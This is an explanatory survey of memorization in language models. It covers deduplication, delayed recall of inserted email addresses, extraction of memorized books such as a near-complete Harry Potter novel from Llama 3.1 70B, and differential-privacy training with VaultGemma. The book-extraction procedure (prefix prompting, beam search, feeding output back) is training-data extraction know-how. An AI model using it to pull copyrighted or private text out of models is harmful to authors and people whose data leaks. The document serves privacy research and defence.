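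It is doubtful that the models saw these sequences only once. One of the two examples in the paper is an automatic message from an Ubuntu help channel that directs Spanish speakers to another channel. Chat logs contain many versions of messages like this. Partway through training, the model's continuation included an instruction for joining the other channel that wasn't in the passage, so the model had probably learned the text from a different version. The second example is a product disclaimer of a kind many blogs use. Duan and colleagues repeated their analysis without sequences that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but a template with a few changed words can pass that filter too.

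Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, controlled the number of exposures more tightly. They fine-tuned models, mainly GPT-2 XL, on Wikipedia text with email addresses from the Enron collection inserted, each exactly once. At regular points they prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of unrelated web text and searched the output for the addresses. The model generated some addresses soon after training on them and others only later, after training on different text. Late in training, the delayed addresses outnumbered the immediate ones.

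The later text seems to matter because it contains parts of the same names. Across 30 saved versions of the model and five repetitions, 177 addresses appeared in this delayed way. When the researchers reran the latest stretch of training without any text that overlapped with the names in those addresses, all but 10 of the 177 stopped appearing. A simple statistical model based mainly on such overlaps also predicted, with 94% precision, which of several addresses with the same first name would appear.

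The overlap may not account for all of that drop. In a separate test with four addresses, the researchers replaced the later training text with fresh text chosen without regard to names, and the model produced the addresses in only about 36% of trials. Many addresses are evidently so close to the threshold that almost any change in the data can push them back below it. Still, a 94% drop is much larger than that test would lead us to expect. No deduplication filter would prevent this kind of recall, since each address is unique and the overlaps are only a few tokens long.

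Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that some strings are simply easier to memorize than others, even when they occur equally often. Their measure compares a string's loss with the best loss a model can reach on it without training on it:

memorization = (lowest loss without the string − loss with the string) / lowest loss without the string

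The model has started to memorize a string when this value rises above zero. Most of the experiments use artificial languages with a known grammar, which can generate as many unseen strings as needed. The value rose above zero at different epochs for different strings. When average loss on new strings was lowest, the model had already memorized nearly all the training strings in one language and a sizable share in another.

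Deduplication makes all strings equally frequent, but they still differ in difficulty. Ghosh and colleagues found it less effective than a method that adapts during training. After each epoch, their method measures the share of held-out strings that have become harder to predict and temporarily leaves out the same share of training strings, starting with those with the lowest loss. A string returns if its loss rises again. This reduced memorization, and the loss on new strings was the same or lower. The method needs many epochs over the same data, so it suits fine-tuning better than a single pass through trillions of tokens.

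### Why deduplication is not just a cure for overfitting

Deduplication reduces a model's recall of its training text and sometimes improves the model, but it differs from regularization because it changes the dataset itself rather than how a model fits a given dataset. The generalization gap can be a misleading guide to whether deduplication has worked.

The wedding sentence appeared in about 0.02% of the documents in each of C4's training and validation sets, so memorizing it lowers both training and validation loss, as with a widely copied software licence. Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss therefore favours the one that memorized the sentence. This kind of overlap is common. In C4, 4.6% of validation documents had a near-duplicate in the training set, as did 14.4% of those in RealNews. Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation sentences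 with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.6 on the others.

Removing the copies can therefore make a model score worse on validation text. Lee and colleagues found that both models trained on deduplicated data had higher perplexity than the original model on validation documents with copies in the training set. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* also reports a higher loss on ordinary C4 validation text after deduplication. The best number of epochs was the same with or without deduplication, so it did not change when overfitting began.

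On other text, the deduplicated models did as well or better. The large model trained without exact repeats had a perplexity on Wikipedia almost 3 points lower than the original model's, even though it had seen fewer tokens. This may be because a model uses some of its capacity to store repeated text. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), an earlier controlled study by Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating a small part of the training data increased loss on new text, though the harm did not grow steadily with the amount of repetition. This could reasonably be called overfitting to the repeated part, and to that extent the overfitting explanation is right.

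Even so, the improvement in loss and the reduction in recall are separate effects. Recall falls because the model trains on each repeated passage fewer times, and it would fall even if the loss on new text stayed the same. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an open model with 20 billion parameters, recommends deduplication for any model that will go into use, because it reduces leakage even where it doesn't improve loss or task scores.

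### What the average leaves for one passage

The twentyfold reduction in copied output comes almost entirely from text that had duplicates, so it doesn't mean that each passage is twenty times less likely to be reproduced. A passage that occurred once before deduplication still occurs once afterwards, and its risk depends on how much of it a model memorizes from a single exposure, which is very little for most passages.

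At the other extreme, suppose a passage has 1,000 exact copies and 3,000 near-copies, the average ratio in SlimPajama, and each near-copy counts as 0.6 of an exact one, for a total of about 2,800 copies. If exact deduplication removes 999 exact copies and no near-copies, about 1,800 remain. Each doubling of the count adds a fixed number of percentage points to the chance of recall, so the effect of deduplication depends on how many times it halves the count. Going from 2,800 to 1,800 is about two thirds of one halving, while reaching a single copy would take more than eleven. The estimate is rough, because it applies values from experiments with a few copies to thousands, and a substring filter would also remove parts of some near-copies. But it may explain why deduplication did not help with the most repeated text in C4. The same difficulty arises with popular books, which many websites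 quote in slightly different forms.

Copies also complicate differential privacy's guarantee, because a limit on the influence of one document doesn't limit the combined influence of a hundred near-identical ones.

Removing some people's data from the training set can cause a model to leak other people's data. Borkar and colleagues deleted from the training data every email address that their prompts had extracted from a fine-tuned model, then fine-tuned again from the start. The new model no longer produced those addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. They had to repeat this four times before the same prompts extracted no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, and the effect was larger than in five control models retrained without deletions. The newly exposed addresses had been about as predictable to the first model as the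 ones it had leaked, so it was probably already close to producing them.

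## Books recalled by current large models

Popular books are a hard case for deduplication. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models to measure how much of 200 books each had memorized. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can compute the probabilities the models give to a text. The books come from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and other developers used as training data.

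Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, memorized the first Harry Potter novel almost completely but other books from the same collection hardly at all. Overfitting is a property of a whole model, so it can't explain a difference between two books in the same training data.

### The probability of an exact continuation

An ordinary prefix test always takes the most probable token, whereas most applications choose at random among the likelier ones, so a passage that fails the test may still come out in one attempt out of three. Cooper and colleagues therefore compute the probability that a model, given fifty tokens of a book, continues with exactly the next fifty:

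p = p₁ × p₂ × ... × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the correct first token, p₂ is the probability of the correct second token given the first, and so on. Running the real passage through the model once gives all fifty probabilities without generating any text. To imitate ordinary use, the calculation keeps only the 40 most probable tokens at each position and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If any correct token falls outside the 40, p is zero.

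Their illustration is a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, in which the narrator calls Tom and Daisy careless people. Given the first part of the sentence, Llama 1 30B had a 35.2% probability of producing the remaining 32 tokens exactly. Someone who typed the opening would get the rest word for word about once in three attempts. For the product of 32 probabilities to be that large, each must be close to 1. Their average (the geometric mean) is

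0.352^(1/32) = 0.968

The number of attempts that gives a 90% chance of at least one exact copy is

ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.352) = 5.3

or six in practice.

Cooper and colleagues count a fifty-token passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of generating it verbatim. At that threshold, the average probability per token is 87%, and about 2,300 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one copy. As a check, they ran the test on four books from 2025, which the Llama models can't have been trained on. In one, Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ or higher.

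A passage that reaches the 0.1% threshold is therefore almost certainly memorized, but many memorized passages don't reach it. The threshold counts 10.1% of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B, while Cooper and colleagues later got 68.5% from their matched comparison. The figures below are best read as the share of a book that someone could extract with modest effort.

To test a whole book, the researchers start a new hundred-token window every ten characters, giving about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one continuation with a p of 0.1% or more. A fifty-token continuation is about 200 characters long, so each character falls inside about 20 continuations and is covered if any one of them meets that threshold. Coverage is therefore higher than the share of windows that meet it.

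### Nearly all of one book and none of another

The table gives coverage, in percent, for nine of the books and five models with 65 to 72 billion parameters.

| Book | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V1 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 34.8 | 36.4 | 96.3 | 12.0 | 58.2 |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 73.6 | 71.8 | 88.8 | 23.7 | 26.9 |
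| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 67.3 | 71.2 | 81.2 | 12.5 | 30.6 |
| *Ulysses* | 1.6 | 10.1 | 76.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| *The Alchemist* | 11.9 | 10.8 | 49.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 3.3 | 3.1 | 39.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 1.5 | 2.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *Fantastic Voyage* | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 81.2% figure for *Nineteen Eighty-Four* covers practically the whole novel, because the file also contains a foreword and an appendix that the model hasn't memorized. Figures below 1% mostly reflect copyright notices, publishers' addresses and lists of page numbers, which many books share.

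An author's fame does not guarantee that a model will recall a book, as with Isaac Asimov's *Fantastic Voyage*. The sample also includes three books by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the authors who sued Meta. Llama 3.1 70B covered 14.3% of his essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9% of his novel *The Water Dancer* and none of his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have not disclosed whether they trained on Books3, so their models' lower figures may be partly due to training on fewer books. Access to Books3 can't explain the differences within the Llama family, because Meta used it for every generation. Newer Llama models generally memorized more of the same books than older ones of similar size. Model size also matters. Llama 3.1 8B covered only 2.6% of the Harry Potter novel, and Pythia 12B, which was also trained on Books3, covered 0.4%.

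Much of the Harry Potter text is far above the threshold. Llama 3.1 70B would produce the exact continuation at least half the time for 43.3% of the book.

Even so, each test begins with fifty tokens of the real book, so extracting a novel this way would require already having half of it. The researchers therefore tried to generate the whole book from its first few words, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which follows several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable, and fed the model's output back to it as the next prompt. The only other help was a chapter heading, which their program inserted whenever the model would have ended the text. After nine tries, some of them to debug the program, they had a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel, with a word-by-word similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 means identical.

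The same program recovered about the first two thirds of Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", some 10,000 words, from a 19-word opening sentence. Given the first paragraph of *Sandman Slim*, the model invented a story about the same hero and then started repeating itself.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, but commercial models can also reproduce long parts of some books, as Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026).

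### What a 0.6% average conceals

Cooper and colleagues also measured recall in the conventional way, by drawing 120,000 random passages from 12,000 books in Books3. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate of the 13 models tested, at only about 0.6%.

Most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage, and a few had more than 80%. The model therefore did not memorize 0.6% of every book, or about 1,200 of the 200,000 books completely and nothing of the rest. Either pattern would give a rate of 0.6% if all the books were equally long.

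Cooper and colleagues' results don't show how many books are heavily memorized. The researchers picked half of the 200 books by hand and added more bestsellers once they saw that famous books were heavily memorized. The other 100 were drawn at random and included *The Alchemist*, at 49.1%, so heavily memorized books are not confined to the hand-picked half. But 100 books are too few to estimate a rate for the whole collection, and the researchers don't try to.

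The low figures for some books also depend on prompt length, and short prompts can make a heavily memorized book appear barely memorized. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Longer prompts did not raise coverage of the 2025 novel, which stayed at zero apart from its copyright notice.

### Why some books and not others

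The obvious explanation is repetition, since the most heavily memorized books are very popular and popular books have many copies online. There is direct evidence that repetition matters for short passages. The seven largest models in the study all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain well-known quotations that appear widely online. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose developers deliberately left whole copyrighted books out of its training data, could still complete lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama that Coates quotes in his book.

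Quotation is a less convincing explanation for an entire novel, because people seldom quote the pages that connect the famous scenes. Complete copies are a likelier source. In the Harry Potter text generated by Llama 3.1 70B, a line about Sirius Black's motorbike differed from the Books3 copy and at first looked like an invention, but it matched editions from before 2004. The generated text also had American spellings where the Books3 copy has British ones. The model had evidently learned at least some of the wording from another copy, though this doesn't show how many copies there were or whether their number explains why the model could recall the book.

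Meta did try to remove duplicates. In its 2024 report on the models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the company describes three steps for its web data:

- For each web address, it kept only the most recent version of the page.
- It used MinHash across the whole dataset to remove documents that were nearly the same.
- It removed lines that appeared more than six times in each group of 30 million documents.

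The second step would probably catch two complete editions of a novel if Meta applied it to books as well. It would miss a novel that one website posts chapter by chapter and another posts as a single file, because each chapter overlaps with only a small part of the full text. The third step would miss any line that differs slightly from page to page. The repetition hypothesis is therefore consistent with Meta's methods, but nobody has tested it by counting the copies of these books in Meta's data, which are not public.

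Cooper and colleagues doubt that a small number of duplicates explains everything, and admit that they don't know what is going on with the newest Llama models. Two other possible explanations, both guesses, are that Meta trained on its book collections more often than on web pages, or that it placed them late in training, when text seems to be easiest to extract.

The results rule out only one explanation for Llama 3.1 70B's memorization, which is that the model fits all of its training data closely. If it did, it would have memorized *Sandman Slim* as well. It also does not seem to be an unusually good predictor in general, since Qwen 2.5 72B has a lower loss and memorized less.

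The memorized books barely affect average loss, like the thousand memorized documents in the earlier example. If memorization again saved 2.4 nats per token, 1,200 memorized novels as long as the first Harry Potter book (about 106,000 tokens) would lower average loss by only 0.00002 nats over the roughly 15 trillion tokens that Meta reports training on.

### What developers measure themselves

Developers often publish recall rates for their own models, usually as averages. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The company ran the fifty-token prefix test on passages sampled evenly from its sources of training data. It counted exact recall and approximate recall, which allows an edit distance of up to 10%.

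The 4B, 12B and 27B models had nearly the same recall rate, and the 1B model had a lower one. All four recalled less than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. Google DeepMind also searched the memorized output for personal information, using a tool that tends to produce false positives, and found none.

The small difference between the three larger models is surprising, because recall rose steeply with size in GPT-2 and the Llama models, and the 27B model also trained on 14 trillion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the 4B. Distillation may be one reason. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma 3 models to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each token. If the teacher has not memorized a passage, it spreads its probabilities over many plausible words, and the student isn't trained to give the original words a high probability. The report doesn't test this idea. Three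 models can also have the same average and differ greatly on particular books. Gemma 2 27B, from the previous generation, covered 21.5% of the Harry Potter novel in the tests by Cooper and colleagues.

On average, approximate recall was about 24 times as common as exact recall, so an exact test would have missed most of the passages that the looser test caught. Some of these near-matches may be lucky guesses, and Google DeepMind does not describe a matched sample of unseen text that would show how many.

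*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a follow-up by Cooper, Lemley and others, found a much smaller ratio when it tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia. Counting near-verbatim output raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%, which is less than double. The two studies used different models, data and tests, so neither ratio is a general rule. Some passages had zero chance of coming out verbatim but an over 85% chance of coming out with minor differences. A developer who reports only exact matches could therefore publish a very low rate for a model that readily reproduces text with a few words changed.

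### Is verbatim recall overstated?

Mireshghallah and Li argue in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that modern pretraining dilutes any single document, because developers use enormous and varied datasets, large batches and very few passes. They say exact extraction usually requires repetition, so text that a model has seen fewer than four times poses no significant privacy, security or copyright risk. They add that a model early in training is not yet capable enough to memorize much, while a model late in training stores general patterns instead of exact wording. They take memorization during fine-tuning more seriously, since it involves small datasets, many epochs and often users' own data.

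They also think the focus on memorization draws attention away from worse problems, such as companies keeping chat logs for years, AI agents leaking documents, and models inferring personal details from harmless-looking text. They classify 48.4% of 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 as dealing with leakage of training data.

In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training on a document once only slightly raised the probability the model assigned to it. Llama 3.1 70B's average memorization rate was 0.6%, and it had memorized almost nothing of most books in the sample. Verbatim recall from pretraining is probably a small risk for an ordinary web page or a little-known novel.

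The claim about skilled models is weaker, because later Llama generations are better models than the earlier ones and recall more of the same books. The 2020 GPT-2 study that Mireshghallah and Li cite as evidence that there is no significant risk is also an odd choice, since its researchers extracted private individuals' contact details. Private text is not always rare, either. Mireshghallah and Li themselves report that a web archive commonly used for training contains about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of which appear on more than one page.

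The condition of fewer than four exposures excludes the works that cause copyright disputes. A bestseller has far more than three copies and quotations online, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The low average extraction rate doesn't help a bestseller's author either, because copyright law generally judges each work separately. Both sides can be right about the same model, since a random passage from Books3 has a very small chance of being extractable even though almost every page of one novel in the collection is.

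Developers could check works for memorization one at a time. Cooper and colleagues took about an hour and a half to run *We Were Eight Years in Power* through Llama 3.1 70B on a machine with four GPUs. Starting a window every 200 characters instead of every ten, as they did, would cut the time by a factor of 20. At that rate, all of Books3 would take about 15,000 machine-hours, or a week on 90 machines, a small expense compared with training the model. The sparser check would miss some passages, but it would find a book the model had memorized in full.

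## VaultGemma and training with differential privacy

Early stopping comes too late to prevent memorization, and deduplication misses near-copies. Differential privacy (DP) limits in advance how much any single piece of training text, however unusual, can change the model. In *The Secret Sharer*, DP was the only defence that eliminated the exposure of the planted number. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained with DP from the start. It showed no measurable recall of its training data, but it performs about as well as a 2019 model trained without DP.

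### Epsilon, delta and the privacy unit

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a piece of text the other lacks. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. "Results" include the outcome of anything a person could do with the finished model, so S can be the event that the model prints a certain phone number. If a model trained without the number would print it with probability p, a model trained with it would print it with probability at most e^ε × p + δ.

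Epsilon sets the factor by which the probability can grow, which is 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 7.4 for ε = 2 and about 3,000 for ε = 8. Delta is a small amount the probability can grow beyond that. Carlini and colleagues say an ε of 1 and a δ below one divided by the number of items in the dataset are typical choices for a strong guarantee. Delta has to be that small because the definition would allow a procedure that published each item in full with probability δ and otherwise revealed nothing.

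The privacy unit is the item by which D and D′ differ. It can be a sequence of tokens, a whole document, or everything one person wrote. An ε of 2 per person is a far stronger guarantee than an ε of 2 per sequence, so it is hard to interpret a value of ε without knowing the unit.

### Clip, add noise, keep count

The usual way to train a network with DP is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change the parameters to lower the loss on a batch of examples. DP-SGD changes this in two ways, and Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, gives the full update. Each step goes as follows:

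1. Pick a random batch by including each example independently with a small probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length L by dividing it by max(1, length of g / L).
4. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise with standard deviation σ × L to every parameter's total, and update the model with the result.

Suppose L is 1 and one example contains a random phone number that the model predicts badly. Its gradient might have a length of 40, which clipping shrinks to 1 without changing the direction. An ordinary sentence with a gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged. After clipping, no example's gradient is longer than 1, and the noise blurs what remains. If σ is 1, no single example's contribution is larger than the typical noise in the same direction.

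The developer then has to calculate the total privacy loss over all the updates. The privacy loss of one update is the logarithm of how much more likely its outcome is with the example in the data than without it. This loss is random, but its distribution is known, so a program can compute the distribution of the sum over all the updates and find the smallest ε that fits the chosen δ. Adding up a separate ε for each update would also be valid, but would give a much larger total. The calculation assumes that the attacker sees the parameters after every update, which is much more than a user of the finished model sees.

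According to *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), this analysis uses the clipping length, the amount of noise, the number of updates and the batch size. It doesn't require the training text, the training loss or the validation loss.

DP-SGD differs from regularization mainly in that it limits the effect of every unit of training data on the model, whether or not the model overfits. Developers choose weight decay, dropout and the stopping point by their effect on average loss, and the earlier experiments showed that average loss can improve while a canary stays fully memorized.

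DP also limits overfitting, because it limits the effect of each training example and the generalization gap is an average of those effects. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) gives the exact limit on the gap as tanh(ε/2) when δ is zero, for any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of tokens predicted correctly. The limit is 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and 0.76 for ε = 2. A small generalization gap does not guarantee DP.

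### The planted number again

Carlini and colleagues tested DP-SGD on the same small network and news text as their other defences. They planted one nine-digit canary, trained for 100 epochs, and set δ to 10⁻⁹. The table shows the results for models trained with the same optimizer. An exposure of about 1 is no better than guessing, and an exposure of about 30 means the canary ranks first among all possible nine-digit numbers.

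| ε | Test loss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No DP | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| 200,000,000 | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

At ε = 0.65, the model learned essentially nothing about the canary, but its test loss was 44% higher than without DP. An attacker guessing blindly has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the number, so a guarantee with ε above about 21, where e^ε passes a billion, does nothing to protect it. Surprisingly, exposure still stayed near 3 at ε = 89 and far beyond, while test loss was as little as 8% higher than without DP.

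Learning less in general doesn't by itself explain why the private models memorized less. A network trained without DP, using plain gradient descent (a weaker optimizer), had an exposure of 9.5 even though its test loss of 1.86 was worse than that of any model in the table.

The protection at large ε must therefore come from the clipping and noise rather than the mathematical guarantee. A random number that appears once has little influence if the training program caps its gradient each time and no other data pushes the model's weights in the same direction. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a little carefully chosen noise and clipping can protect well. But they trained one model per setting, and none with clipping alone, so we can't tell from their table which of the two mattered more.

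In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters for three epochs on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that preceded an address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

Clipping alone had mixed effects. Llama 3.2 1B produced 64.4% of the secrets with ten copies after ordinary training and almost none after training with clipping, but the clipped model produced every secret with fifty copies. In Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised recall of secrets with fifty copies from 61.7% to 83.3%. When the researchers also added noise, for an ε of 5, none of the 9,600 attempts across the four models and three training runs recovered a secret. Ten random samples per secret didn't recover any either.

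Clipping alone is therefore not a dependable defence against repeated secrets. Adding noise lowered accuracy considerably in this experiment. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, Llama 3.2 1B got 80.7% right with clipping alone and 47.4% with noise added. Recall may have fallen partly because the model learned less overall. Noor and colleagues used batches of only 64 examples, which is a poor setting for DP, so a better-tuned run would probably lose less accuracy.

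### One billion parameters trained privately

The training program adds the same amount of noise whether it sums 64 gradients or half a million, so in a large batch the direction many gradients share is easier to distinguish from the noise. In *VaultGemma*, a post announcing Google's model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) recommend training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would use without DP.

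VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters and was trained with 100,000 updates. With that many parameters and a σ of 0.61, the noise added to the summed gradients is about 19,000 times as long as the clipping length. Each update used about 518,000 sequences, so if all their gradients pointed the same way, the sum could be up to 518,000 clipping lengths long, compared with 1,000 for a batch of 1,000 sequences.

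Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that they trained on the 13-trillion-token mixture used for Google's earlier Gemma 2 27B, cut into about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. The privacy unit is one sequence, and the guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences, which is about the largest value usually advised.

Based on these figures, each sequence had about a one in 24,500 chance of being in any given batch, and the model trained on it about four times on average. In total, this very small model processed about 53 trillion tokens during training, whereas Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 14 trillion.

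For a fifty-token passage that occurs in only one sequence, the guarantee is very strong. If a model that never saw the passage would produce it with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵, the factor of 7.4 hardly matters, and δ limits the trained model's probability of producing it to about one in 9 billion. Making 100,000 attempts doesn't help the attacker much, because the same inequality bounds the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and δ is added only once.

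Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorization on about a million samples of the training data, using the prefix test that Google DeepMind had used for Gemma 3. They detected none, exact or approximate, but found some in every earlier Gemma model they compared.

This is good evidence, and in one respect it goes beyond the guarantee, since web data contain many passages that appear far more than once. But finding no match in a million samples only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about three in a million. The test also reports an average, whereas Cooper and colleagues looked at individual books. And a model with 1 billion parameters would memorize relatively little even without differential privacy, as the smaller Llama models did with books.

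Small size can't be the whole explanation, though, because researchers extracted hundreds of memorized texts from GPT-2, which is not much larger and has similar abilities.

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, trained without DP, and with GPT-2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
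| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap is widest in trivia, where the model has to produce a particular fact instead of choosing among a few answers. Feldman's long-tail argument would predict this, because a model that can't learn much from a single example loses the most on facts that appear in few examples.

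Researchers still treat VaultGemma as the leading example of a model pretrained with DP. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a June conference talk, presented it as proof that DP works "at production scale", and studies from September and November 2026 used it when they needed a DP-pretrained model. That suggests nobody has openly released a larger one. If so, DP pretraining has not been tested at the size at which models recall whole novels.

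### What private models get wrong

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues measured the loss of factual knowledge more directly in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. They then split the result into individual claims and used another language model to check each claim against the real article.

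VaultGemma got 43.2% of its claims right on articles about AI products, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science articles, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%. Both comparisons are imperfect, because Gemma 3 1B trained on different data, while Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data mixture, is twice as large. But both models scored well above VaultGemma on every set of articles, so the direction of the effect on accuracy is clear.

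VaultGemma compares less favorably with GPT-2 than the benchmark table suggests. All the science articles date from after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 had not. GPT-2 still got 39.1% of its claims right, essentially the same score as VaultGemma. On AI products, which mostly didn't exist when GPT-2 was trained, VaultGemma led by 15 points.

In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On the AI articles, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not measurably improve its accuracy on these articles. Five graduate students checked a sample of claims by hand and also found more errors with DP.

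Average loss was again a poor guide to factual accuracy. On many science topics, the privately fine-tuned model had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but got fewer facts right. Ramesh and colleagues found that DP spreads the model's predictions over more candidate words, which gives wrong answers more probability. This could plausibly explain the lower accuracy, but they demonstrate it properly only in a toy model.

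They also measured how often a fact must recur before a model learns it. They trained the smallest GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 epochs. Without DP, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch, or 900 times in all.

This overstates the problem for large-scale training. VaultGemma has an ε of 2 but evidently learned about products that appeared after 2019, because each training update averages across half a million sequences and popular facts appear in many of them. The experiment is more relevant to a hospital or company that fine-tunes a small model on a modest number of private records.

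### Ten copies of one passage

Sinha and McKenna describe the guarantee informally. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it. This is the intended behaviour for public knowledge, and it also means that how well a private or copyrighted passage is protected depends on how many sequences contain it.

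The definition compares datasets that differ in one unit. Suppose a passage appears in ten sequences. To compare this dataset with one that lacks the passage, remove the copies one at a time. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of e², or 7.4, so ten removals can change it by

(e²)¹⁰ = e²⁰ ≈ 485 million

The guarantee therefore covers all ten copies together only at ε = 20. The δ terms also grow along the chain, because each later step multiplies the allowances from the earlier ones:

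δ × (1 + e² + e⁴ + ... + e¹⁸) ≈ 0.008

Ganesh quotes a simpler general rule, under which k copies have an epsilon of kε and a delta of k × e^(kε) × δ. With VaultGemma's values, the delta for ten copies is 0.53, a looser bound than the sum above. An exact calculation for DP-SGD gives a tighter bound than either formula, but Ganesh notes that at a fixed delta, the epsilon for k copies is still at least k times the epsilon for one.

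How much this matters depends on how easy the secret is to guess. Che and colleagues show that, when δ = 0, the chance of extracting a secret with one guess is at most the smaller of e^ε × p and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − p), where p is the chance of guessing it without the model. The table applies this limit to VaultGemma, with δ included.

| Secret | Blind guess | Limit with one copy | Limit with ten copies |
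|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 50% | 93% | about 100% |
| A nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | 7.5 in a billion | 49% |
| Fifty tokens of ordinary prose | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 1 in 9 billion | 0.8% |

Even with a single copy, the guarantee allows an attacker to become quite sure of a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a person has a certain disease. At thirteen copies the sum of the δ terms passes 1, and on this calculation the guarantee no longer limits anything, for a passage of any length. With the exact method, this would happen at a somewhat higher number of copies. Famous passages from a bestselling novel appear on many websites, probably far more than that number.

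These are limits on the worst case, and actual leakage is usually much lower. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, the formal epsilon for a secret with fifty copies would be at least 250, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection, yet none of the secrets came out. Clipping and noise seem to reduce leakage considerably even when the formal guarantee is this weak, as they did for the planted number in *The Secret Sharer*. But a developer who relies on this effect has only test results and no proof, and a stronger attack could overturn those results.

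Some of the repetition comes from the training process. Sinha and colleagues sampled documents from better sources more often, up to seven times, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. They treat each repeat as a separate unit, so for a document sampled seven times the guarantee applies at ε = 14, a factor of 1.2 million. Removing exact and near duplicates before training would make the guarantee more meaningful, so deduplication and DP complement each other.

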